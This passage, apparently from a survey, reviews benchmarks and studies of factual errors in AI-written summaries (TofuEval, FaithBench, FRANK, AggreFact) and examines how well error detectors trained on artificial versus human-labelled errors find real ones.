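Conversation transcripts seem harder to summarize than news. Tang and colleagues tested five models for TofuEval, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did best. But when the requested topic was central to the transcript, it made errors in 22.2% of its interview summaries and 10.9% of its council meeting summaries. In RAGTruth, GPT-3.5-Turbo made errors in 5.7% of its news summaries. Some of this gap may come from differences in the annotators or in the instructions given to the model.

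A comparison within TofuEval doesn't have this problem. About a quarter of the topics were marginal, meaning that the speakers barely discussed them. The table shows the average share of summaries with errors across the five models:

| Transcripts | Main topics | Marginal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 37.2% | 46.0% |
| Council meetings | 30.4% | 43.6% |

Extrinsic information accounted for much of the increase. When the transcript contained little about a topic, the models filled the summary with inferences from background knowledge. The exception was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which tended to write about something else in the transcript or occasionally stated that the speakers had not discussed the topic. The mix of errors therefore depends partly on what the user asks for, and a model that makes mostly intrinsic errors on one request can make many extrinsic ones on another.

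Ramprasad, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains*, had GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5-XL, an open model from Google, summarize 50 news articles, 50 medical papers and 50 US bills. They hired linguists, doctors and lawyers to check the summaries. Somewhat surprisingly, both models made more errors on news than on the medical papers or bills. The errors on news were also more often extrinsic, while those on the specialised texts usually misstated something in the source.

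Ramprasad and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on so much news that they added details from that training to their summaries. To check for this exposure, they gave each model only the title of a document and asked for an overview of the subject. The overviews shared more wording with the original document when it was a news article, which suggests that the training data contained more text of that kind.

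A simpler explanation for part of the result is that both models copied more from the medical papers than from the other texts, and copying prevents errors, as it did for the pointer-generator network. The instruction was also only to summarize the article, with no warning against adding anything. A stricter instruction might have prevented some of the extrinsic errors on news. With two models and one prompt, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

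Annotators also left comments on errors that didn't fit the categories. Some summaries gave a misleading overall impression, for instance by turning a specific finding into a general one. An editing program would have difficulty creating such errors because there may be no single wrong word.

### FaithBench

Bao and colleagues designed FaithBench to cover newer models and harder errors. The published 2025 version has 750 summaries, up from 660 in the preprint. They started from the leaderboard of Vectara, a company that ranks language models by how often its own detector finds errors in their summaries. They chose ten models, mostly small, cheap ones because more people use them.

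They then ran five detectors on the summaries: two from Google, one from Vectara, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo prompted to act as judges. They counted a summary as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. The team ranked the source passages by how many of their ten summaries were challenging and kept 115 with at least seven. They then removed sports reports that the annotators couldn't follow and passages with stray captions or advertisements, leaving 75.

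Some of the passages were written to trick models. One says that "Hourglass" is a song by the duo Disclosure and that *Hourglass* is James Taylor's fourteenth studio album. GPT-4o wrote that the song appears on the album. The error is real, but few ordinary documents would provoke it. It belongs in a separate category that Belikova and Rykov place between natural and synthetic errors, for errors that researchers elicit under arranged conditions.

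At least two people annotated each summary. In the next table, each summary has the worst label that any of them gave it. The figures are percentages of 75 summaries per model, so one summary is 1.3 percentage points.

| Model | Unwanted | Questionable | Benign | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48.0 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 32.0 |
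| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 48.0 | 13.3 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 13.3 | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 56.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 30.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.3 | 9.3 | 5.3 | 20.0 |
| Command-R | 68.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.3 | 8.0 | 6.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.3 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 14.7 |
| All ten | 56.5 | 10.3 | 9.9 | 23.3 |

The definition of an error can change a model's rank considerably. Claude-3.5-Sonnet ties for third if only unwanted errors count, but drops to seventh if benign additions count too, because the worst error in a fifth of its summaries was an addition that readers would accept. The method of combining annotators' labels matters less. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, used the most severe label that a majority supported. This gave 396 unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 consistent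 summaries, so 28 more of the 750 were consistent.

These percentages don't estimate how often the models make errors in normal use, as Bao and colleagues warn. The selection removed passages whose summaries the detectors agreed about, which excluded many correct summaries, but also many with errors that every detector catches and any with errors that every detector misses. The excluded errors probably include obvious swaps of names and numbers, so we can't tell from FaithBench how common those still are.

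### How detectors scored on FaithBench

Bao and colleagues counted unwanted and questionable summaries as errors and the rest as acceptable. RAGAS, which uses GPT-4o to break a summary into separate claims and check each one, had the highest balanced accuracy, at 62.3%. Guessing gives 50%. Models that judged the whole summary scored up to 61.2%. Detectors built for the task, including Vectara's own, scored between 48.7% and 55.3%.

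The detectors mostly failed by passing summaries with unwanted errors as consistent. Nine of the 13 made over 70% of their mistakes this way.

The selection explains part of these low scores. If three of the five detectors approve a summary and two reject it, at least two must be wrong. A dataset full of such cases therefore limits the five detectors' average score, however good they are. These cases also seem to be hard for other detectors. Tamber and colleagues tested o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that played no part in the selection. With the same prompt, its balanced accuracy was 83.2% on RAGTruth's summaries, 75.6% on TofuEval's council meetings and 63.3% on FaithBench. GPT-4o, which did take part in the selection, fell by a similar amount, from 85.1% on RAGTruth to 62.5% on FaithBench. Tamber and colleagues had left out the benign and questionable summaries, so disputed labels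 can't account for the whole drop.

Showing the judge how people had labelled the other nine summaries of the same passage gave much better results. With this help, o3-mini reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for its best prompt without examples. A language model is therefore capable of detecting such errors, but the method needs human labels for each document, which most users of a detector don't have. Even with these labels, o3-mini missed many of the errors.

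### The newest models

For models from 2026, there are ratings but no comparable count of errors by category. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on five datasets, which included very long documents, science news, multilingual legal texts and video. Three annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities without knowing who had written it. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those of every model on informativeness and faithfulness. The annotators rated the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 as more coherent than the human ones.

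Liu and colleagues also used four automatic methods that split a summary into claims and check each claim against outside sources. Human summaries again scored higher on average, by 0.04 to 0.13. The models' remaining errors were concentrated in claims that required reasoning or combining information. These methods check whether a claim is true, rather than whether the original text supports it, so they do not flag true information that the summarizer added.

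When Liu and colleagues checked claims only against the source, the human summaries scored below the average of the five models on one dataset, science news. The instructions for that dataset had invited writers to explain technical terms. The instructions for the other four datasets forbade outside information, and there the human summaries still scored above the average. Liu and colleagues argue that checking against the source alone is unfair to people, because they usually add background deliberately while models more often invent it. For training a detector of unsupported statements, it is more useful to know that the instructions partly determine how many extrinsic errors the summaries contain.

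Leaderboards publish error rates for new models soon after release. Vectara's covers over 130 models, but its rates come from a detector. Tamber and colleagues compared the detector's ranking of the ten FaithBench models with the ranking from human labels and found that the two ordered 16 of the 45 pairs of models differently. The judge with labelled examples got six pairs wrong. A detector that misses errors will make a model look more accurate than it is, and if it misses some kinds of error more than others, the ranking will favour models that make the kinds it misses most.

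### Have the errors changed?

The strongest language models of 2023 very probably made fewer errors on news than the best systems in FRANK did. BART made errors in 27% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries, and GPT-4 in 7.8% of its news summaries. The annotators and instructions differed, but both teams counted true statements as errors if the article didn't support them. Shorter summaries don't explain GPT-4's lower rate. The error density that Niu and colleagues report implies that its summaries were about 100 words long, which is longer than the typical three-sentence summary in FRANK. Mistral-7B did much worse than BART, so the improvement doesn't extend to all language models.

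The 92% error rate on XSum comes from summarizers trained on that dataset's reference summaries. A model that is only instructed to summarize hasn't learned from them to add facts. Extrinsic errors remain common, but in TofuEval and in the tests by Ramprasad and colleagues, the likelier sources are vague requests and the model's background knowledge.

Comparisons of other rates are less reliable. According to Belikova and Rykov, scores from two benchmarks are directly comparable only if the benchmarks have similar examples, labels, units and measures. Even just changing the unit from sentences to summaries can reverse a result. In TofuEval's council meetings, WizardLM-13B made errors in fewer of its sentences about main topics than the smaller WizardLM-7B did (15.8% against 21.3%), but in more of its summaries (41.3% against 35.6%). This can happen if the larger model writes more sentences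 or spreads its errors over more summaries.

Errors may also have become subtler, as is often assumed, but the datasets can't show by how much. Tamber and colleagues cautiously suggest that recent models' errors may be more nuanced and harder to identify. This is plausible, since when a model rarely confuses names, other errors make up a larger share of the total, as they did for the pretrained systems in FRANK. But FaithBench left out the easy cases on purpose. TofuEval has categories for opinions stated as fact and for shifts in nuance, which earlier schemes lacked, so we don't know how often FRANK's summarizers made the same mistakes. In RAGTruth, where annotators marked every error they found, many were still evident.

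The annotators' strictness matters most for subtle errors. The language models that *DIAL-SUMMER* tested as judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all struggled to find summary sentences that changed the meaning of a conversation. *DIAL-SUMMER* suggests as one explanation that the models tolerate more change than the annotators, who followed a moderately strict rule. Under a looser rule, some of those sentences would not have counted as errors.

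## Do detectors trained on artificial errors recognise real ones?

Real summarizers make different errors from the artificial ones, so a detector trained on artificial errors may do well in training but poorly in use. Goyal and Durrett measured this by training the same detectors on artificial and on human-labelled data, then scoring them on summaries that people had checked.

### Two artificial training sets and three detectors

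The first artificial set had 50,000 of the FactCC examples, which come from CNN/DailyMail, and a similar number made by applying the same rules to XSum. The second set had 40,000 examples for each collection and came from the paraphrasing model described in the previous section.

All the detectors started from ELECTRA, a pretrained language model with 110 million parameters. The simplest one, the sentence detector, reads the article and the summary together and gives the whole summary one label, as FactCC does.

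DAE (dependency arc entailment) works on smaller pieces. A parser links each word of the summary to the word it depends on grammatically, and DAE judges each link, or arc, separately. For example, the arc between the words "seven games" is supported if there are seven games in the article. DAE rejects the summary if any arc is unsupported.

Training DAE requires a label for every arc, which annotators rarely provide. The third detector, DAE-Weak, makes do with one label per summary. If a summary is supported, all its arcs must be. If it isn't, at least one arc must be wrong, and it should be one that doesn't also occur in the article. Let F be the arcs that have to be supported under these rules, and p the probability that the detector gives to an arc being supported. For an unsupported summary, training maximises

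log (product of p over the arcs in F) + log (1 − product of p over the other arcs)

The first term is highest when the detector classifies every arc in F as supported. The second is highest when it confidently classifies at least one of the other arcs as unsupported. For a supported summary, only the first term applies.

The CNN/DailyMail test used the 503 items in the FactCC test set. For XSum, Goyal and Durrett used 500 of the 2,500 summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, and counted a summary as unsupported if the annotators marked any word in it. The table compares balanced accuracy on these real summaries with scores on artificial examples held back from training.

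| Training data | Detector | CNN/DailyMail, artificial | CNN/DailyMail, real | XSum, artificial | XSum, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC rules | Sentence | 96.4 | 72.3 | 96.1 | 50.9 |
| FactCC rules | DAE | 95.4 | 76.7 | 94.3 | 51.2 |
| FactCC rules | DAE-Weak | 94.8 | 75.2 | 95.3 | 53.6 |
| Paraphrases | Sentence | 91.2 | 64.4 | 97.9 | 54.2 |
| Paraphrases | DAE | 97.3 | 72.1 | 97.1 | 53.0 |
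| Paraphrases | DAE-Weak | 97.8 | 71.1 | 95.9 | 51.6 |

The detectors learned the artificial task almost perfectly, so more training of the same kind would hardly have helped. But on XSum they did about as well as guessing. If one in ten of the 500 test summaries is supported, as in the wider collection, the best score of 54.2% could be due to chance.

The ranking of the detectors on CNN/DailyMail is also uncertain. The test set has only 62 unsupported summaries, and each one caught adds 0.8 points to balanced accuracy, so five or six summaries could account for DAE's lead over the sentence detector. The drop of about 20 points from artificial to real summaries is much too large for so few summaries to explain. The paraphrases were supposed to contain more realistic mistakes, but all three detectors scored lower with them than with the FactCC rules.

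Goyal and Durrett also tracked accuracy during training. It rose steadily on artificial examples but fluctuated on a human-labelled validation set, especially with the FactCC rules. They used that validation set to choose which version of each detector to keep, so the 76.7% depended on real labelled summaries even though the detector never trained on them. A developer with only artificial data might easily keep a worse version.

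### What 2,000 human labels added

Goyal and Durrett then trained the same three detectors on the other 2,000 annotated XSum summaries. The sentence detector scored 65.6%, DAE-Weak 70.9% and DAE 78.7%. All three scored higher than when they were trained on 40,000 or 50,000 artificial examples.

Word-level labels made a large difference. DAE and DAE-Weak were trained on the same summaries, but only DAE used the annotators' marks on individual words, and it scored 7.8 points higher. The FactCC rules produce such marks automatically, but DAE scored only 51.2% on XSum when trained with them.

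This comparison favours the human labels, because the training and test summaries came from the same summarizers and the same annotators. To check how much the summarizer mattered, Goyal and Durrett left each one out of the training data in turn and tested DAE on its summaries. DAE scored between 74.1% and 85.3%. Adding 200 summaries from the missing system changed the score by less than three points, and lowered it in three of four cases. So a detector trained on labelled summaries from some systems also worked on summaries from another, at least when all the systems were trained on XSum's reference summaries.

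The resulting detector was also useful for training summarizers. When Goyal and Durrett trained a summarizer on XSum and skipped the words DAE had flagged in the reference summaries, human judges rated 46.5% of its output as factual, compared with 37.4% for ordinary training. The judges saw summaries of only 50 articles, but seven people rated each summary.

### Real errors from the wrong dataset

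On CNN/DailyMail, the best detector trained on human XSum labels scored 55.9%, while the best detector trained on artificial errors scored 76.7% on the same test. Training on artificial errors made from CNN/DailyMail articles therefore worked better for that dataset than training on real errors from XSum, where summarizers mostly go wrong by adding facts.

Goyal and Durrett attribute the failure to the different errors in the two datasets, but part of it may have been a badly placed threshold. A detector trained on the annotated XSum summaries, about nine in ten of which are unsupported, will tend to reject summaries, while almost nine in ten in the FactCC test set are supported. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, later ran the published DAE, trained on the XSum labels, on the same 503 items. With a threshold chosen using labelled CNN/DailyMail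 examples, it scored 70.4%, a gain of 14.5 points. The published version may differ in other ways from the one in the original experiment, but the gain suggests that the detector could distinguish better CNN/DailyMail summaries from worse ones and that its threshold was badly placed.

Poor transfer between kinds of text also occurs outside summarisation and in later detectors. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026), which investigates the internal mechanisms of language models, reports that detectors trained on one domain do not generalise to others.

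### FRANK's test of automatic metrics

Pagnoni and colleagues instead used FRANK to measure how closely automatic scores follow human ones. A summary's human score is the average of its sentence labels, and its FactCC score is the share of its sentences that FactCC classifies as correct.

A simple correlation across all 2,250 summaries would be misleading. CNN/DailyMail summaries are long and often correct, while XSum summaries are short and nearly always wrong, so a metric that measured only length would correlate well with factuality. But it might be useless for deciding which of two summaries by the same system is better. Pagnoni and colleagues found signs of this problem in FEQA, a question-and-answer metric like QuestEval. It correlated with human scores across the whole collection, but hardly at all among the summaries of any one system.

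They therefore used partial correlations, which remove the effect of the system and the dataset. If M is the metric's score for a summary and H the human score, the calculation amounts to this:

M′ = M − average M for the same system and dataset

H′ = H − average H for the same system and dataset

partial correlation = correlation between M′ and H′

Partial Pearson correlations reflect only differences in a metric's scores between summaries by the same system on the same dataset. The next table gives these correlations for six of the metrics.

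| Metric | Basis of the score | All | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore precision | Similarity of summary words to article words | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | Training on artificial errors | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| DAE, 2020 version | Training on artificial errors | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-1 | Word overlap with the reference summary | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| QAGS | Questions and answers | 0.06 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
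| FEQA | Questions and answers | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

All of these correlations are low. A correlation of 0.20 means that FactCC's scores account for about 4% of the variation in human scores. FactCC did no better on CNN/DailyMail than BERTScore, a general similarity measure that isn't trained on labelled errors, and did worse on XSum. FactCC's overall rank correlation was higher, however, at 0.30 compared with 0.24 for BERTScore, so neither is clearly the better metric. DAE was at a disadvantage on CNN/DailyMail because its input was limited to 128 tokens for the article and summary together, and most of those articles are much longer.

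Both detectors trained on artificial errors had correlations close to zero by raw scores on XSum, which agrees with Goyal and Durrett's result. Their rank correlations were higher, at 0.25 and 0.28, but these are difficult to interpret because a simple baseline in the same test had a correlation of 0.00 by raw scores and −0.45 by ranks.

Pagnoni and colleagues tested which errors each metric detects by leaving out one group of errors at a time and measuring the change in correlation. FactCC was better than any other metric at detecting errors within a statement, but it was nearly uncorrelated with errors between statements (coreference and discourse links). This is to be expected, since its training errors were made by editing single sentences.

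However, metrics that were not trained on artificial errors have the same weakness. In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on FRANK with BERTScore, BARTScore and a newer version of DAE trained on human labels. BARTScore measures how likely the summarizer BART is to produce the summary from the article. All three metrics generally did worst on errors between statements.

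The results for DAE conflict. Pagnoni and colleagues found that the 2020 version had the strongest link to these errors of any metric they tested, and they credited its arc-by-arc judgements. Guo and colleagues blamed the same arc-by-arc judgements for the newer version's failure. Training data may explain the conflict better, since the newer version was trained on one-sentence XSum summaries, which contain almost no such errors.

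Pagnoni and colleagues also report that FactCC and DAE did significantly better on CNN/DailyMail summaries by older systems without pretraining. They conclude that artificial errors most resemble the mistakes of those systems. In the caption of the chart with these results, however, they state the opposite, that the correlations are highest for pretrained systems. Their conclusion is plausible, given how errors changed with pretraining, but it needs support from other data.

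### Katter and the goldfish

In *On the Intractability to Synthesize Factual Inconsistencies in Summarization*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at errors between statements by examining the FRANK errors that two of the best available detectors had missed. One of these detectors, MFMA, was trained on artificial summaries that a language model wrote by filling in masked names and phrases.

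The other detector was SummaC-Conv, by Laban and colleagues. It relies mainly on datasets for natural language inference (NLI), in which people wrote pairs of statements and labelled whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only its last layer was trained on FactCC's artificial examples.

The table shows the percentage of errors in each category that the detectors missed. It includes FactFT, a detector that Luo and colleagues trained on human-labelled summaries.

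| Error category | MFMA | SummaC-Conv | FactFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 67.9 | 67.9 | 51.9 |
| Discourse link | 66.7 | 57.1 | 47.6 |
| Grammatical | 30.6 | 31.6 | 23.5 |
| Predicate | 21.9 | 18.1 | 6.7 |
| Entity | 20.6 | 23.4 | 7.8 |
| Circumstance | 20.0 | 15.5 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-article | 9.6 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Luo and colleagues describe the results for MFMA and SummaC-Conv in the first two rows as worse than random guessing. This is a little unfair, because random guessing that catches half of the errors also rejects half of the correct summaries. The figures for discourse links are also imprecise. All three are multiples of 1/21, so the category may contain as few as 21 summaries. If so, MFMA missed 14 of them and SummaC-Conv missed 12.

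Two examples show what the detectors missed. In the first, an article reports Mr Katter as saying the Government believed Mr Gordon would quit after he was accused of domestic violence. The summary reads, "Mr Katter said he would quit after he was accused of domestic violence." The second "he" is unchanged from the article but now refers to Mr Katter. As in FRANK's vaccine example, the error comes from a missing name, so swapping pronouns would not produce it.

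In the second example, an article about fish in the wild gives goldfish a weight of up to 2kg, and koi carp a weight of up to 8kg and a length of one metre. The summary reads, "Goldfish are being caught weighing up to 8kg and one metre in length." The summarizer dropped the carp and attributed their measurements to the goldfish. Every word of the summary appears in the article, in the same order, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar words or for a name in an unexpected place has little evidence of the error.

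### Human labels against FactCC data, with the same model

Luo and colleagues built FactFT from a version of DeBERTa, a 0.9-billion-parameter language model already trained on NLI data. After removing summaries that shared an article with the test sets, they had 2,857 human-labelled summaries for training. A large model can memorise so few examples instead of learning from them, so they kept DeBERTa's weights fixed and trained a small number of added ones, equal to 0.14% of the total. They also trained the same model on FactCC's artificial data alone, which gives a fairer comparison than unrelated detectors would. The figures below are balanced accuracy on the six datasets that Laban and colleagues assembled.

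| Test set | FactFT (human labels) | Same model, FactCC data | SummaC-Conv | MFMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 82.3 | 78.0 | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| FactCC | 91.0 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 84.5 |
| FRANK | 87.1 | 78.2 | 81.6 | 81.3 |
| SummEval | 85.7 | 74.2 | 81.7 | 75.5 |
| Polytope | 51.0 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 58.0 |
| XSumFaith | 57.7 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 53.6 |
| Average | 75.8 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 69.6 |

FactFT had the highest average, only 1.4 points above SummaC-Conv. The same model trained on artificial data matched SummaC-Conv. The original FactCC detector, which had similar training data but a much weaker base model, averaged 62.9% on these datasets. Changes to the model and its input therefore added 11.5 points, while replacing artificial errors with real ones added 1.4.

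However, the average understates the value of the human labels because it includes Polytope. According to Tang, Goyal and colleagues, Polytope's original labels also penalise omissions and repetition, which don't affect whether the article supports the summary. Under those labels, only about 41 of its 634 test summaries count as good. Without Polytope, FactFT averages 80.8%, compared with 77.1% for the same model trained on artificial data.

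The threshold was also a problem on Polytope. Luo and colleagues calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen supported summary higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. On this measure, which doesn't depend on a threshold, FactFT beat SummaC-Conv on Polytope by 66.8% to 62.4%, and its lead across all six datasets grew to 5.7 points.

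FactFT's weakness on XSumFaith, the set of annotations by Maynez and colleagues, is more serious because SummaC-Conv beat it there on both measures. Only 129 of FactFT's 2,857 training summaries came from XSum articles. Luo and colleagues suggest that the detector rejected summaries too often because it had seen so few XSum examples, and few of those were supported summaries. Goyal and Durrett found the reverse problem, with labels from XSum being a poor guide to CNN/DailyMail.

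The model trained on the artificial data scored 66.0% on XSumFaith, which is surprisingly high given that none of Goyal and Durrett's artificially trained detectors had scored above 54.2% on summaries from the same source. Detectors trained on artificial errors can therefore perform well above chance on XSum, and a stronger base model could make up part of the shortfall. But 66.0% is still well below the 78.7% that Goyal and Durrett's much smaller model reached with human XSum labels.

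### Are these errors intractable?

The title of the paper by Luo and colleagues calls creating such errors intractable, which is stronger than their argument supports. They argue that existing programs edit words or phrases, while many real errors involve whole clauses or several sentences. Developers could add a rule for every kind of error that a detector misses, with or without a language model's help, but they would have to keep adding rules as new kinds appeared. Luo and colleagues doubt that this "accident-and-patch" approach can scale. Their concern about the work involved is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that nobody can produce the errors.

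Their own examples are in fact easy to produce. Deleting six consecutive words ("2kg and koi carp up to") from the article's sentence about fish gives exactly the false summary. For the Katter example, a program could replace the words between "said" and "would" with "he".

Assigning the right label is harder. A program that deleted everything after "2kg" would leave a correct statement about goldfish, and many other deletions would not leave a complete sentence. It's usually safe to assume that an entity swap produces an error, but a person or program has to check the result of a deletion against the article, which is the work that artificial data was supposed to avoid.

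In another of their examples, the summary combines two sentences. The footballer Andros Townsend answered criticism from Paul Merson after scoring for England, but in the summary Merson criticises Townsend "after scoring for England against Italy". Luo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no existing method created errors by fusing statements in this way. *InFi-Check* has since introduced a procedure that merges sentences.

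FactFT's results suggest that artificial training data is not the main obstacle. FactFT was trained on real errors and still missed 51.9% of coreference errors and 47.6% of discourse link errors. SummaC-Conv, trained mostly on human-written statements, missed as many coreference errors as MFMA. These errors are evidently hard for several kinds of detector, perhaps because finding them requires working out what a pronoun or measurement refers to in both the source and the summary. Human annotators also overlook missing referents, so some labels may be wrong.

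Transfer also succeeded in a recent study of scientific peer reviews. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a detector trained only on errors that a language model had inserted into reviews found all 20 genuine errors in a separate set of reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%.

### Older and newer summarizers

Many of the summaries in these experiments' test sets were written by systems that were already out of date. Tang, Goyal and colleagues suspected that detectors had improved mainly at finding the obvious errors such systems make. To check, they combined nine labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and divided the summaries into three groups by the system that wrote them.

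The old group includes the pointer-generator network and Bottom-Up, from before summarizers used the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. The middle group contains early Transformer systems such as BERTSum, and the newest contains the later pretrained systems BART, PEGASUS and T5. Of the 3,100 CNN/DailyMail summaries in the test set, 70% come from the old group, so a single overall score would mostly reflect those systems' errors.

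Combining the datasets also revealed 100 summaries that had opposite human labels in two datasets, nearly always FRANK and XSumFaith. The researchers settled these cases by hand.

They tested nine detectors, four of which were different prompts for ChatGPT. The table gives balanced accuracy for the other five and for the simplest prompt, a yes-or-no question about whether the summary is consistent with the article. They set a separate threshold for each dataset and group for each detector that needed one.

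| Detector | CNN/DailyMail: old | Middle | Newest | XSum: old | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE (human XSum labels) | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
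| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |

On CNN/DailyMail, all nine detectors did worse on the newest group of summaries than on the old group, and their average fell from 72.6% to 59.8%. QAFactEval, which generates and answers questions, was the best detector on old summaries but lost almost 19 points on the newest. On XSum, however, wherever a comparison is possible, the five detectors other than ChatGPT did about as well on the newest summaries as on older ones, or slightly better.

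This partly supports what Pagnoni and colleagues wrote about older systems, but not their explanation. Neither FactCC nor MFMA was among the nine detectors. QAFactEval and ChatGPT did not learn from FactCC-style errors, yet their performance also declined. The newest CNN/DailyMail summaries were harder for detectors in general, so we can't tell from the decline how much training on artificial errors contributes to it.

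Comparing the two versions of SummaC comes closer to isolating that effect. Both use the same kind of NLI model to compare sentences, but only SummaC-Conv has a layer trained on FactCC's artificial examples. It did better than SummaC-ZS in five of the six groups, by 7 points on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries and by almost 11 on the newest XSum ones. The extra layer also uses more of the article's sentences, so some of the gain may come from its design rather than its training data.

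The ranking on CNN/DailyMail changed with the scoring method. When Tang, Goyal and colleagues pooled the newest summaries and gave each detector a single threshold, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0%, while QuestEval rose to 70.2% and took first place. ChatGPT's yes-or-no prompt also fell, from 66.2% to 56.3%, even though it has no threshold. Combining the datasets differently can therefore change a score by about 10 points, roughly as much as the difference in scores between old and new summaries.

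DAE's result on the newest XSum summaries was more stable. It was trained on human labels from older XSum systems but scored 73.1% on newer ones with separate thresholds and 70.2% with a single threshold, which was significantly better than any other detector. The labels remained useful when the summarizers changed, as they had in Goyal and Durrett's test with one system left out. They were much less useful on the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, where DAE scored 59.4% and 65.4%.

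AggreFact contains no summaries by large language models. FaithBench does contain them, but it was designed to be difficult, so comparing detectors' scores on the two benchmarks can't measure a further decline.

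## Why do artificial errors transfer badly, and are they easier to spot?

A detector can score above 90% on artificial errors and do little better than guessing on real XSum summaries. Summarizers may make kinds of errors that the detector is bad at finding, and may also make familiar kinds in forms that are harder to find. It's useful to know how much each contributes, because a developer could fix the first problem by changing the proportions of the training errors, but the second requires changing the errors themselves.

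### Splitting the gap in two

Suppose that every error belongs to one category, c. Let p_c be the category's share of the real errors and q_c its share of the artificial ones. Let m_c,real and m_c,art be the detector's miss rates, meaning the fraction of real and artificial errors in that category that it fails to flag. The overall miss rates are then

R_real = sum over c of p_c × m_c,real

R_art = sum over c of q_c × m_c,art

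and the difference between them splits into two parts:

R_real − R_art = sum over c of (p_c − q_c) × m_c,art + sum over c of p_c × (m_c,real − m_c,art)

The first sum, the mix term, is positive when real summaries contain more of the error categories that the detector misses in artificial data. The second, the within-category term, is positive when real errors are harder to find than artificial errors of the same category.

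Here is an invented detector and two error mixes:

| Category | Detection rate | Share of artificial errors | Share of real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Discourse | 35% | 5% | 30% |
| Unsupported addition | 60% | 5% | 50% |

The detector finds about 86% of the artificial errors (0.90 × 90% + 0.05 × 35% + 0.05 × 60%). With the same detection rates, it finds about 59% of the real ones (0.20 × 90% + 0.30 × 35% + 0.50 × 60%). The 27-point drop comes from the different mix of errors, since the detector is as good as before at finding each kind.

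Suppose that real errors are also harder to detect within each category, so that the detector finds only 70% of the entity errors, 30% of the discourse errors and 40% of the unsupported additions. Its recall on real errors drops to 43%. The total gap between artificial and real errors is then about 43 points, with 27 due to the different mix of categories and 16 due to lower recall within categories.

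These two numbers depend on how the terms are weighted and how finely the categories divide the errors. One could equally weight the mix term by the real miss rates and the within-category term by the artificial mix, which would split the same gap into about 24 and 19 points. FRANK puts swapped pronouns and pronouns with no referent into one category, so if a detector finds only swapped pronouns, its misses count towards the within-category term. If each error had its own category, the same misses would count towards the mix term.

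The formula can't be used for a category that the artificial data lacks. FactCC contains no out-of-article errors, so m_c,art has no value for that category and would have to be estimated from other artificial data. The formula also leaves out false alarms on correct summaries, which determine the other half of balanced accuracy.

### Evidence that the mix matters

Even among artificial errors, some categories are much easier to detect than others. When Gabriel and colleagues inserted three entity errors into XSum references, the average score from FEQA, the question-and-answer metric, fell from 27.9 to 15.8. Three errors of other kinds lowered it only to 26.1. A test set full of entity swaps would therefore make FEQA look much more sensitive than a set full of other errors would.

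The mix of error types used in training also matters, because it can change the miss rates. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to write false versions of CNN/DailyMail reference summaries, instructing it to make about half the errors intrinsic and half extrinsic. They trained detectors on the results and tested them on four collections of real summaries. With training sets of the same size, leaving out the summaries with intrinsic errors lowered the average score by 5.0 points, from 74.2% to 69.1%, and leaving out those with extrinsic errors lowered it by 2.2. Utama and colleagues attribute the difference to the test data, because intrinsic errors dominate in collections built from CNN/DailyMail.

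Some types of error are also hard to create on purpose. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied errors in mathematical models that language models write from descriptions of planning problems. They distinguished 83 types of error but injected only those for which they could construct a defensible example. They kept these 1,266 injected cases separate from 6,292 natural ones, so the reader doesn't have to assume that both sets have the same mix of errors.

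### Harder errors within a category

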